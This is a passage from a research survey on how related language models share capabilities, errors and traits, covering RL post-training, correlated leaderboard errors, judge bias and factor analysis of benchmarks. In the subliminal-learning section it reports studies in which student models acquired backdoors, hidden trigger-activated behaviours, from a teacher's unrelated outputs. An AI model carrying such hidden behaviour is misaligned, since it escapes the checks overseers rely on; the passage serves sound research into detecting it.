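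Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made the comparison question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts. The last column of the table applies the error consistency formula to their counts, treating a question as an error if the model never solved it.

| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only its starting model | Neither | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
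| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 0.85 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.92 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.95 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 0.76 |

These values are high even though the models differ greatly in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right on its first attempt 96% of the time and its starting model 12% of the time, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Related models can therefore solve nearly the same problems when given many attempts but have very different levels of capability in ordinary use.

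All four models lost more questions than they gained, though chance could explain some of the smaller differences. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts may succeed in one batch of attempts and fail in the next, so two batches from the starting model would not match perfectly either.

Other experiments showed clear gains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes the most striking case, a family of programming puzzles on which the starting model failed in all 128 attempts but which it solved completely after reinforcement learning in stages. This does not prove that the ability was absent, because a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 attempts 88% of the time. But no practical amount of sampling would have made the starting model as good as the trained one.

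In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed the pretraining data themselves, which let them see how gains from reinforcement learning arise. They taught a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single steps. It then learned to combine several steps into one, and solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

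Gains may be more likely when a task requires several steps that depend on each other. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that its starting model could not solve in 64 attempts, and failed one that the starting model had solved. The researchers call this a substantial expansion, but it is little more than the variation on 100 mathematics problems that were not part of the training, where the trained model gained three and lost three.

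Their comparison of siblings is more convincing. A second model, fine-tuned on worked examples of the same 200 training problems, solved 73 of the search questions, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. Nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement-learning model, and one only by the fine-tuned model. Wu and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. From the same base and dataset, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt on Minerva, a science and mathematics test (41% to 36%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (67% to 55%). The choice of method can therefore make siblings differ in what they can solve at all, and which method does better depends on the task.

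The training schedule also matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered average pass@256, while training organised around the limits of the model's current ability raised it above the base model's. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model that had not finished pre-training improved results both with one attempt and with 32.

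*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills that complete solutions require but almost never combines them, training can teach the combination, but only if the model succeeds often enough to earn some reward. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some checkpoints had mastered every separate skill but still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A few worked examples of combining the skills were enough to start learning.

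A base model therefore makes some abilities much easier to reach than others, but it does not set a fixed ceiling. Models from the same base that are trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on familiar kinds of problems are likely to share most of their limits. Training that teaches new combinations of skills, or distillation from a stronger teacher, can make their abilities diverge.

### Traits that pass between relatives

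A shared base can also affect what one model learns from another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it produce unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers often acquired the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect required the teacher and student to share a base. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model.

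Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain the condition. A simplified version goes as follows. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared base by a small change Δ, and let J be the table of how much each output on the training prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by about JΔ. A student that starts at the base and takes one small step of size η to reduce its squared distance from those outputs will change its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is:

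Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student cannot move away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ, whatever the prompts are about. If the student has a different base from the teacher, its outputs respond differently to its weights, so this is no longer guaranteed.

Teachers can pass on more than preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites experiments in which students acquired backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, and the ability to predict another network's outputs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picked up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the original trait could miss the change.

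It is still unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the light fine-tuning method that Itzhak and colleagues also used. Researchers have reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether those results depend on LoRA too. If they do, hidden traits may pass much less readily between sibling models whose developers retrain all the weights.

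## Error overlap among released models

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of released models, many of them much larger than those in the experiments, answered the same questions. These records show how often the models make the same mistakes, but they cannot isolate the effect of one step in a lineage as an experiment can.

### Shared wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers downloadable models and uses 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. The researchers started with its 500 most accurate models and kept 349, with at most five from any individual who fine-tunes other developers' models. Stanford University's leaderboard, HELM, provided answers from 71 models, many of them closed, to 14,042 questions with four options each.

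When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice among the wrong options. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Exceeding it is only weak evidence of shared lineage, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Differences between pairs are more informative about lineage than these averages.

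The researchers estimated those differences with a regression, which separates the effect of each feature of a pair from the effects of the others. The table shows how many percentage points each feature adds to the rate of identical wrong answers. The accuracy row combines three of the study's coefficients.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
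| Same architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Difference in size greater by one standard deviation | −2.2 | – |

On Hugging Face, two otherwise average models with different companies and architectures would give the same answer on about 40% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 54% for a pair with the same company and architecture. On HELM, accuracy matters much more than the company, and two accurate models from rival companies typically share more wrong answers than two average models from one company.

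Architecture is only a rough guide to lineage, since developers can train models of the same design separately. The published margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the regression treats all 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent. The listed features explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

### Near-identical models

Two pairs of models on HELM were far more alike than the others. In one pair, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. They agreed so often because Meta built the vision model on the related language model.

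The other pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, came from different companies. They gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. There were roughly 3,100 such questions, about 22% of the total, so the models chose different wrong options on only about four. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Shared training data is unlikely to produce such close agreement, since even reruns of a single recipe can differ considerably. It seems more likely that the two names referred to the same model or to very close relatives, or that the leaderboard recorded one model's answers twice. The answers alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. Writer has since named another lab's model as the base of a later Palmyra version, but that does not show where the earlier version came from.

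### Overlap among more capable models

Goel and colleagues examined whether errors become more similar as models improve. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They then calculated each model's average CAPA, the chance-corrected measure of similarity, with the other models in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer so that common ancestry would not account for the result.

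Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both tests that Goel and colleagues used, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the Big-Bench tasks. CAPA, their similarity measure, can also rise because models become more confident, but the trend remained when the researchers ignored the probabilities and used only the chosen options. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

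A smaller comparison suggests that instruction tuning can outweigh a shared developer. Falcon3 Mamba and the Falcon3 transformer come from the same institute but have different architectures. Goel and colleagues compared both with transformers of similar size and accuracy from Meta (Llama) and Mistral.

| Pair | CAPA between base models | CAPA between instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
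| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons had the most similar errors. After instruction tuning, the Falcon transformer's errors overlapped more with those of competing models than with those of the other Falcon. The comparison covers only a handful of models, and some of the increase in overlap after instruction tuning may come from greater confidence. Still, the result fits the evidence from sibling models that later training can matter more than a shared origin.

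### Whether the questions explain the trend

Strong models might share more errors simply because they now miss only the hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards to allow for this. Garg also co-wrote the original leaderboard study.

One study used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then predicts how often each model should be right. Any correlation between two models beyond those predictions is excess. Allowing for difficulty removed most of the apparent excess correlation and left some pairs with slightly negative values.

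Jo and colleagues' results do not show that the models err independently. Their method gives every answer option its own difficulty, so a wrong option that attracts most models counts as a hard item. The method would therefore attribute the models' agreement to the question even if they had all learned the same falsehood.

The difficulty estimates also depend on which models are in the data. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, because any question that all those models got wrong looked hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible adjustment can explain away any pattern of agreement.

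On HELM, the researchers could not determine whether the overlap in errors came from difficult questions or from similar models. On the Hugging Face data, however, the models formed two clusters when the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one. The clusters matched developers and model families better than subjects such as mathematics. This is evidence that lineage affects which questions a model misses, even after adjusting for difficulty.

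In a simpler check, Goel and colleagues found about the same similarity on easy and hard questions, with a slight increase on the hardest. But they averaged over models of all capability levels, so the check does not show whether the trend with capability holds among equally difficult questions.

The wrong options on a multiple-choice test can also make error agreement rise with capability. Suppose that when weak models err, they choose at random among three wrong options, while strong models all rule out the same one and choose at random between the other two. Two weak models will then give the same answer on 33% of their joint errors and two strong models on 50%, even if the models have nothing else in common.

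Faulty answer keys can have an even larger effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and models err independently, picking a wrong option at random. Two models that know 60% of the answers would give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that know 90%, the rate would be 73%.

There is some evidence that models' apparent errors are sometimes valid answers. In *Stands to Reason* (2025), people rechecked models' apparent mistakes on an idiom-recognition test and judged many of the larger models' answers valid. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 27 questions on which every text-generating model in its panel disagreed with the reference answer. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that some reference answers were wrong and others were a matter of opinion.

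*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the answer key gives B and all four models chose D. In the same study, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku gave the same answer on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong (67%), compared with the 31% expected from how often each model chose each letter. With so few questions, a few faulty ones could account for much of the difference.

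Other results suggest that faulty answer keys are only part of the explanation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on rough numerical estimates were correlated. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. However, small models make many real errors, so faulty keys should matter least for them. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 between models' yes-or-no outputs even on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

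Forecasting questions avoid the problem of faulty answer keys because events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, even unrelated forecasts can produce a correlation this high, because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who gave unrelated answers averaging 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have an error correlation of 0.86 on questions where either outcome was equally likely.

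The overlap in errors among released models is well established, but it is unclear how much of its rise with capability comes from the models themselves and how much from faulty answer keys, which Goel and colleagues did not test for. The most direct test would be to recheck the answer keys for the questions that strong models miss and then recalculate the trend.

### Models from 2026

Chen reports error correlations for models that were current in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of mostly easy tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

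The gap on MMLU-Pro could easily be due to chance, because the comparison used only 200 questions and the 15 models included just nine same-company pairs, three each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The results suggest that models from one company still share somewhat more errors, but they are not a test of whether overlap rises with capability.

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of leading models with more than 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions. Two models with 70% accuracy and independent errors would differ on about half. The leading models are thus more alike than they would be if their errors were independent, but one will often answer correctly where another fails.

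### Why changing families may not help much

People often recommend checking a model's work with a model from another family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 downloadable models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. They had the models judge whether claims were true and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim.

The family comparison used linear probes rather than the models' written answers. Linear probes are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Gorbett and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on claims they knew to be true or false. The mass-mean probe averages the activations for true claims and for false claims separately, then classifies a new claim by which average its activations are closer to. The other kind uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

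With mass-mean probes, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic probes, the error correlation was also higher within families (0.42) than across them (0.35), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

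This follows from the joint-error formula, in which changing families directly affects only the part due to correlation, not the part expected by chance. The table shows both parts for the three families with more than one model. It leaves out the other two families because their models could appear only in cross-family pairs and were less accurate than average, which would distort the comparison.

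| Probe and pair | Error correlation | Shared by chance | Added by correlation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

With mass-mean probes, correlation accounts for only half of the errors shared by models in the same family, and pairing models from different families removes less than a quarter of that half. The choice of individual models matters far more. Across all pairs and datasets, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

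Even the lower correlation may not be due to lineage. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was no longer statistically significant, although this left much less data.

These figures may not carry over to written answers. Gorbett and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to answering "Yes". When they set the thresholds so that the probes and the outputs accepted the same number of claims, shared acceptance of false claims was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The difference came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so the experiment does not show how much families differ when models reason before answering.

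### Predicting shared errors from writing

If family names are a poor guide to shared errors, a direct comparison of how models write might work better. Tieman and Markou collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink them. Compression works by exploiting patterns. If two replies have patterns in common, a file that contains both will be smaller than the two compressed separately. Let C(x) be the compressed size of reply x, and C(xy) the compressed size of x followed by y:

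compression distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If the second reply added nothing new, the distance would be close to 0.

Raw distances also depend on the replies' length and characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of each reply, which changes only their order, and recalculated the distances. They used the shuffled distances to predict the real ones and took the difference as their score. They interpret this score as the diversity of the processes that produce the text, although they cannot observe those processes directly.

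Pairs of models with higher diversity scores chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their replies were in meaning. The association was negative on every benchmark but modest, and squaring the average correlation suggests that the score accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with stronger programs for measuring similarity in meaning, and it was also weaker with the compression programs bzip2 and gzip.

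A modest association can still help in choosing a group of models. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five and selected the 200 most diverse. They compared these with groups of similar accuracy, requiring at least three models in a group to give the same answer.

| Per 100 questions | Diverse groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
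| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, mainly because their members made the same mistake less often, so wrong majorities were rarer. When the rule required four matching answers, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered.

The study measures similarity in writing, not ancestry. A low score could come from a shared base model, similar post-training or similar hidden instructions from the provider. This may not matter to someone choosing a group of models, but in a study of lineage the score cannot replace a documented family tree.

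### Judging and hiring

Shared errors distort scores when one model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a case study in which one model, the judge, supplied the answer key for the others. This method counts a wrong answer as correct if the judge made the same mistake, and counts a right answer as an error if the judge got the question wrong.

In the earlier example of models X, Y and W, using X as the judge would put Y's accuracy at 81%, slightly above its true 80%. W answers 95% of the questions correctly but would score only 84%, because X would mark most of W's correct answers wrong on questions that X itself gets wrong. In the study, judges likewise overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. They overrated models most when those models came from the same company as the judge or had the same architecture.

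Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges graded written answers. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, gave 71% to Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% to Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the two models had scored 41% and 51%, respectively.

All nine judge models gave higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, but much of it arose because the models most similar to a strong judge were also more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. The bias extended to models from other families, so excluding models from the judge's own family would not remove it.

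Differences between models can also help with training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on answers from smaller models already trained on the task. The larger models improved more on tasks where their errors initially overlapped less with those of the smaller models. The association weakened to −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy, but it suggests that a model learns more from a teacher with different knowledge.

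The hiring case study in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used 20 models to rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from human ratings was about 0.65. Coming from the same company added 0.02 to the correlation, which is within the margin of error.

The study then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. If all 20 used the same model, they would choose the same people, and 75% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Choosing only among one company's models raised that share somewhat, but much less than having every employer use the same model. Some exclusion is reasonable because some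 applicants suit none of the jobs.

The effects were more mixed when each employer could hire only one person. If all the employers used the same model, applicants who received offers received several and could choose the job they liked best. But the employers were less likely to hire the best applicants. Among the simulations that used models, employers did best with the latest model from each company. Those models shared more errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy made up for it.

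### What observation cannot show

Undisclosed relationships between models make the effect of lineage look smaller than it is. If Palmyra X v3 and text-unicorn are related, the leaderboard study wrongly counted them as unrelated.

Distillation between companies could also make stronger models' errors more similar, even without a general tendency to converge. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid the effects of distillation, but this does not rule out distillation from a rival's model. Tieman and Markou suggest that distillation may be one reason their 38 models, from 20 providers, were so alike, but this is an intuition they did not test.

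Family names, by contrast, can make lineage look more important than it is. Models released under one name are often similar in size and may have learned from web pages collected at about the same time. Two unrelated models matched in these ways might share just as many errors. A researcher can match models by size, as Gorbett and colleagues did, but few companies disclose when they collected their data or exactly what it contained.

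## What benchmark scores show about families of models

Benchmark averages cover a wide range of tasks and show capability profiles directly, though they don't show which questions a model got wrong. If the models in a family share a characteristic profile, a table of their scores should show it. But strong models beat weak ones at almost everything, which can hide smaller differences in what each model is relatively good at.

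If factor analysis of a table of benchmark scores finds a strong general factor, one number per model is enough to reconstruct most of the table. The factor describes how those models differ. It does not prove that a single ability underlies all the tasks, or that the same factor would appear in a different set of models.

### How many dimensions researchers find

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the benchmark scores of 29 language models and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The sample was small, and many of the models were related. OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of the 29, including successive versions of the same Cohere models. The three factors also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum for an acceptable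 fit.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed base models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component was close to an average of all the benchmarks, and the next two emphasised reasoning and programming.

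More recent analyses differ in the number of factors they find. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor was enough to describe scores on ten widely used benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) kept eight factors.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Dimensions kept | Variation they account for |
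|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 82% (largest: 33%) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 3 | About 97% (largest: nearly 80%) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | At least 85% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because analysts often rotate factors to make them easier to interpret. Suppose a maths test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.3 on two factors, and a history test has loadings of 0.8 and −0.3. The first factor looks general and accounts for 88% of the variation the two factors explain. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.78 and 0.35 for maths and 0.35 and 0.78 for history, which looks like a separate ability for each subject. Both versions imply a correlation of 0.55 between the tests, so we cannot tell from the scores which is right. Burnell and colleagues rotated their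 factors, so their largest factor is not comparable with Ruan and colleagues' first component.

The number of factors found also depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. Maimon and colleagues relied partly on a common rule that keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. That rule is lenient on its own, because pure noise in a table of 60 models and 44 tests would produce eigenvalues as high as about 3.4.

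### How the choice of models changes the result

A general factor can be strong even when families have clearly different profiles. The table below gives invented scores for two samples of models. In both samples, every model in lineage A scores 10 points higher in maths than in history, and every model in lineage B does the reverse. The samples differ only in how much the models vary in overall level.

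| Model | Maths, wide range | History, wide range | Maths, narrow range | History, narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 30 | 20 | 85 | 75 |
| A, medium | 60 | 50 | 87 | 77 |
| A, large | 90 | 80 | 89 | 79 |
| B, small | 20 | 30 | 75 | 85 |
| B, medium | 50 | 60 | 77 | 87 |
| B, large | 80 | 90 | 79 | 89 |

When two tests correlate at r, the main component accounts for (1 + |r|) / 2 of the variation. In the wide sample, r is 0.92, so the main component is a general dimension that accounts for 96% of the variation, leaving only 4% for differences in profile. In the narrow sample, r is −0.81, and the main component is the contrast between maths and history, which accounts for 90%.

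Real samples of models usually span a wide range of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. It cautions that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

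Near-copies also distort the correlation between test scores. Suppose four unrelated models each score either 60 or 80 in maths and in history, with one model for each combination, so the two scores are uncorrelated. If the sample also includes eight near-copies of the model that scored 80 on both, the correlation rises to 0.40 and a general factor appears. If the eight are instead copies of the model that scored 60 in maths and 80 in history, the correlation falls to −0.40, and models that are better at one subject tend to look worse at the other. In both cases the correlation comes only from which model people chose to copy.

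How similar related models are depends on how they are related. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports typical correlations of about 0.90 between checkpoints in a series, 0.78 between successive versions, 0.71 between merged or lightly fine-tuned models, and 0.44 to 0.65 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. This order is only approximate because the figures come from different tests and differently built groups. Still, it suggests that a dozen community fine-tunes of one model would distort an analysis more than a dozen pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from separate lineages.

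The most direct remedy for near-duplicate models is to remove them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this. They used clustering and their own judgement to discard near-duplicates from 3,862 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, leaving 591. A general factor still accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, so near-duplicates are not the main reason the factor appears.

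Removing models at random is a weaker check than removing close relatives, and a pattern in Ali's data survived the first but not the second. Maimon and colleagues recovered nearly the same eight factors after removing a random 30% of their models, but the remaining 70% would still contain relatives from most of the 24 families. Their factors could therefore also depend on relatives.

### Whether the general factor is only size

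Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. The analysis covers 4,395 models from a later version of the same leaderboard, scored on 19 groups of tasks from Big-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

Kearns then assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, because they level off near the guessing rate and near 100%. Kearns also let size influence the factors directly. With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concluded that the single general factor had been an illusion.

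Kearns's own results suggest that the S-shaped curve, rather than size, broke up the dominant factor. A version with the curve but no information about size produced almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Allowing for size also left much of the overlap between tasks in place, as the average rank correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size belongs in the analysis because including it improved the fit by more than enough to justify the added complexity, but general ability remains after allowing for it.

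A link with size also may not make the general factor less real. Larger models may score higher on everything because size improves a broad ability. In that case, the factor measures that ability, and size is one of its causes. Kearns's argument is more persuasive as a warning about samples. A developer that releases one recipe in five sizes adds five models that differ mainly in how high they score overall. This strengthens the general factor but gives no evidence about how abilities are connected.

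### Estimating the effect of a family

Some researchers include the family in the statistical model instead of removing relatives. For each model, Ruan and colleagues relate a list of capabilities to the amount of computation used in training:

capabilities = θ × log(training computation) + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, estimated from its members. Within a family, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation, and this relationship accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Families differed in how much capability they gained from the same amount of computation. A model's level is therefore fairly predictable from larger and smaller models in its family, but much less so from a model in another family that used the same amount of computation.

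Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, use a simpler form for 12 leaderboard benchmarks:

skills = α + β × (size and training data)

Here β is the same for every family, while each family has its own α for each skill. A family with a high α for mathematics and a low one for following instructions would keep that imbalance at every size. Studies of lineage look for this kind of family profile. However, the equation assumes that the profile stays constant within a family, so a good fit supports that assumption only if alternatives fit worse.

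Neither approach isolates the effect of a shared base model. Ruan and colleagues' main analysis contains only base models, and models of different sizes in the same family share a training recipe but not weights. Cai and colleagues treat a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families. To estimate the effect of a shared base, an analysis would need separate terms for the base model and the post-training, and data on several models post-trained differently from each base.

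In the sample studied by Burnell and colleagues, instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). This suggests that post-training can change a model's relative strengths as well as its overall capability, although the correlations are imprecise and do not account for differences in size or developer.

### What is left after the general factor

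A general factor that explains 75% of the variation in scores leaves 25% for differences in the models' relative strengths and for noise. It also applies only to the benchmarks in the analysis. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave visual pattern puzzles to at most ten models, the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' averages on standard benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first dimension had positive weights on every benchmark listed and accounted for about half of the variation. Models that scored high on the second tended to be good at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer, but relatively poor at understanding images and video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on the second dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude,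 and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data. Near-copies of the same model may also have strengthened it, since the top five models include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the bottom five include two versions of GPT-4o as well as the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which would often be from the same family, and this could make families look more uniform than they are.

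Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) avoids some of these problems by calculating separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. It compares each Claude model's result on each index with that model's general level. Most generations did better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than expected from their general level. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within one point of their general level.

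Epoch AI offers two interpretations of the general factor. One deep ability may improve performance on every task, or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. If there is one deep ability, related models could differ in overall performance but hardly in their relative strengths. If the abilities are separate, a developer could give two related models quite different strengths by training them for different purposes.

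Epoch AI acknowledges that the Claude pattern is weak evidence for separate abilities. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become equally strong at mathematics as a side effect. The narrowing gap in mathematics would also fit this view if it came from more mathematics training. But companies seldom disclose which versions share a base, so outsiders can link the pattern to the developer but not to inherited weights.

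Grammar may be another skill that varies by developer. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, found low grammar scores for strong GPT models and high ones for Gemini models. The paper had selected questions that fooled a panel of models from five companies, which could have put those models' relatives at a disadvantage. It therefore rescored each family on questions that had fooled at least two panel models from other companies. OpenAI's average changed by −0.014 and Google's by 0.022, both within the margin of error, so the selection of questions does not explain the difference between them.

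### Models with similar overall scores

Two models can get the same score on a general index and still differ considerably in practice. Epoch AI's index combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index measures general capability, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very capable in its own field.

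Maimon and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by which of two answers people prefer. Two models had nearly identical ratings, 1322 and 1316, but clearly different scores on the eight factors.

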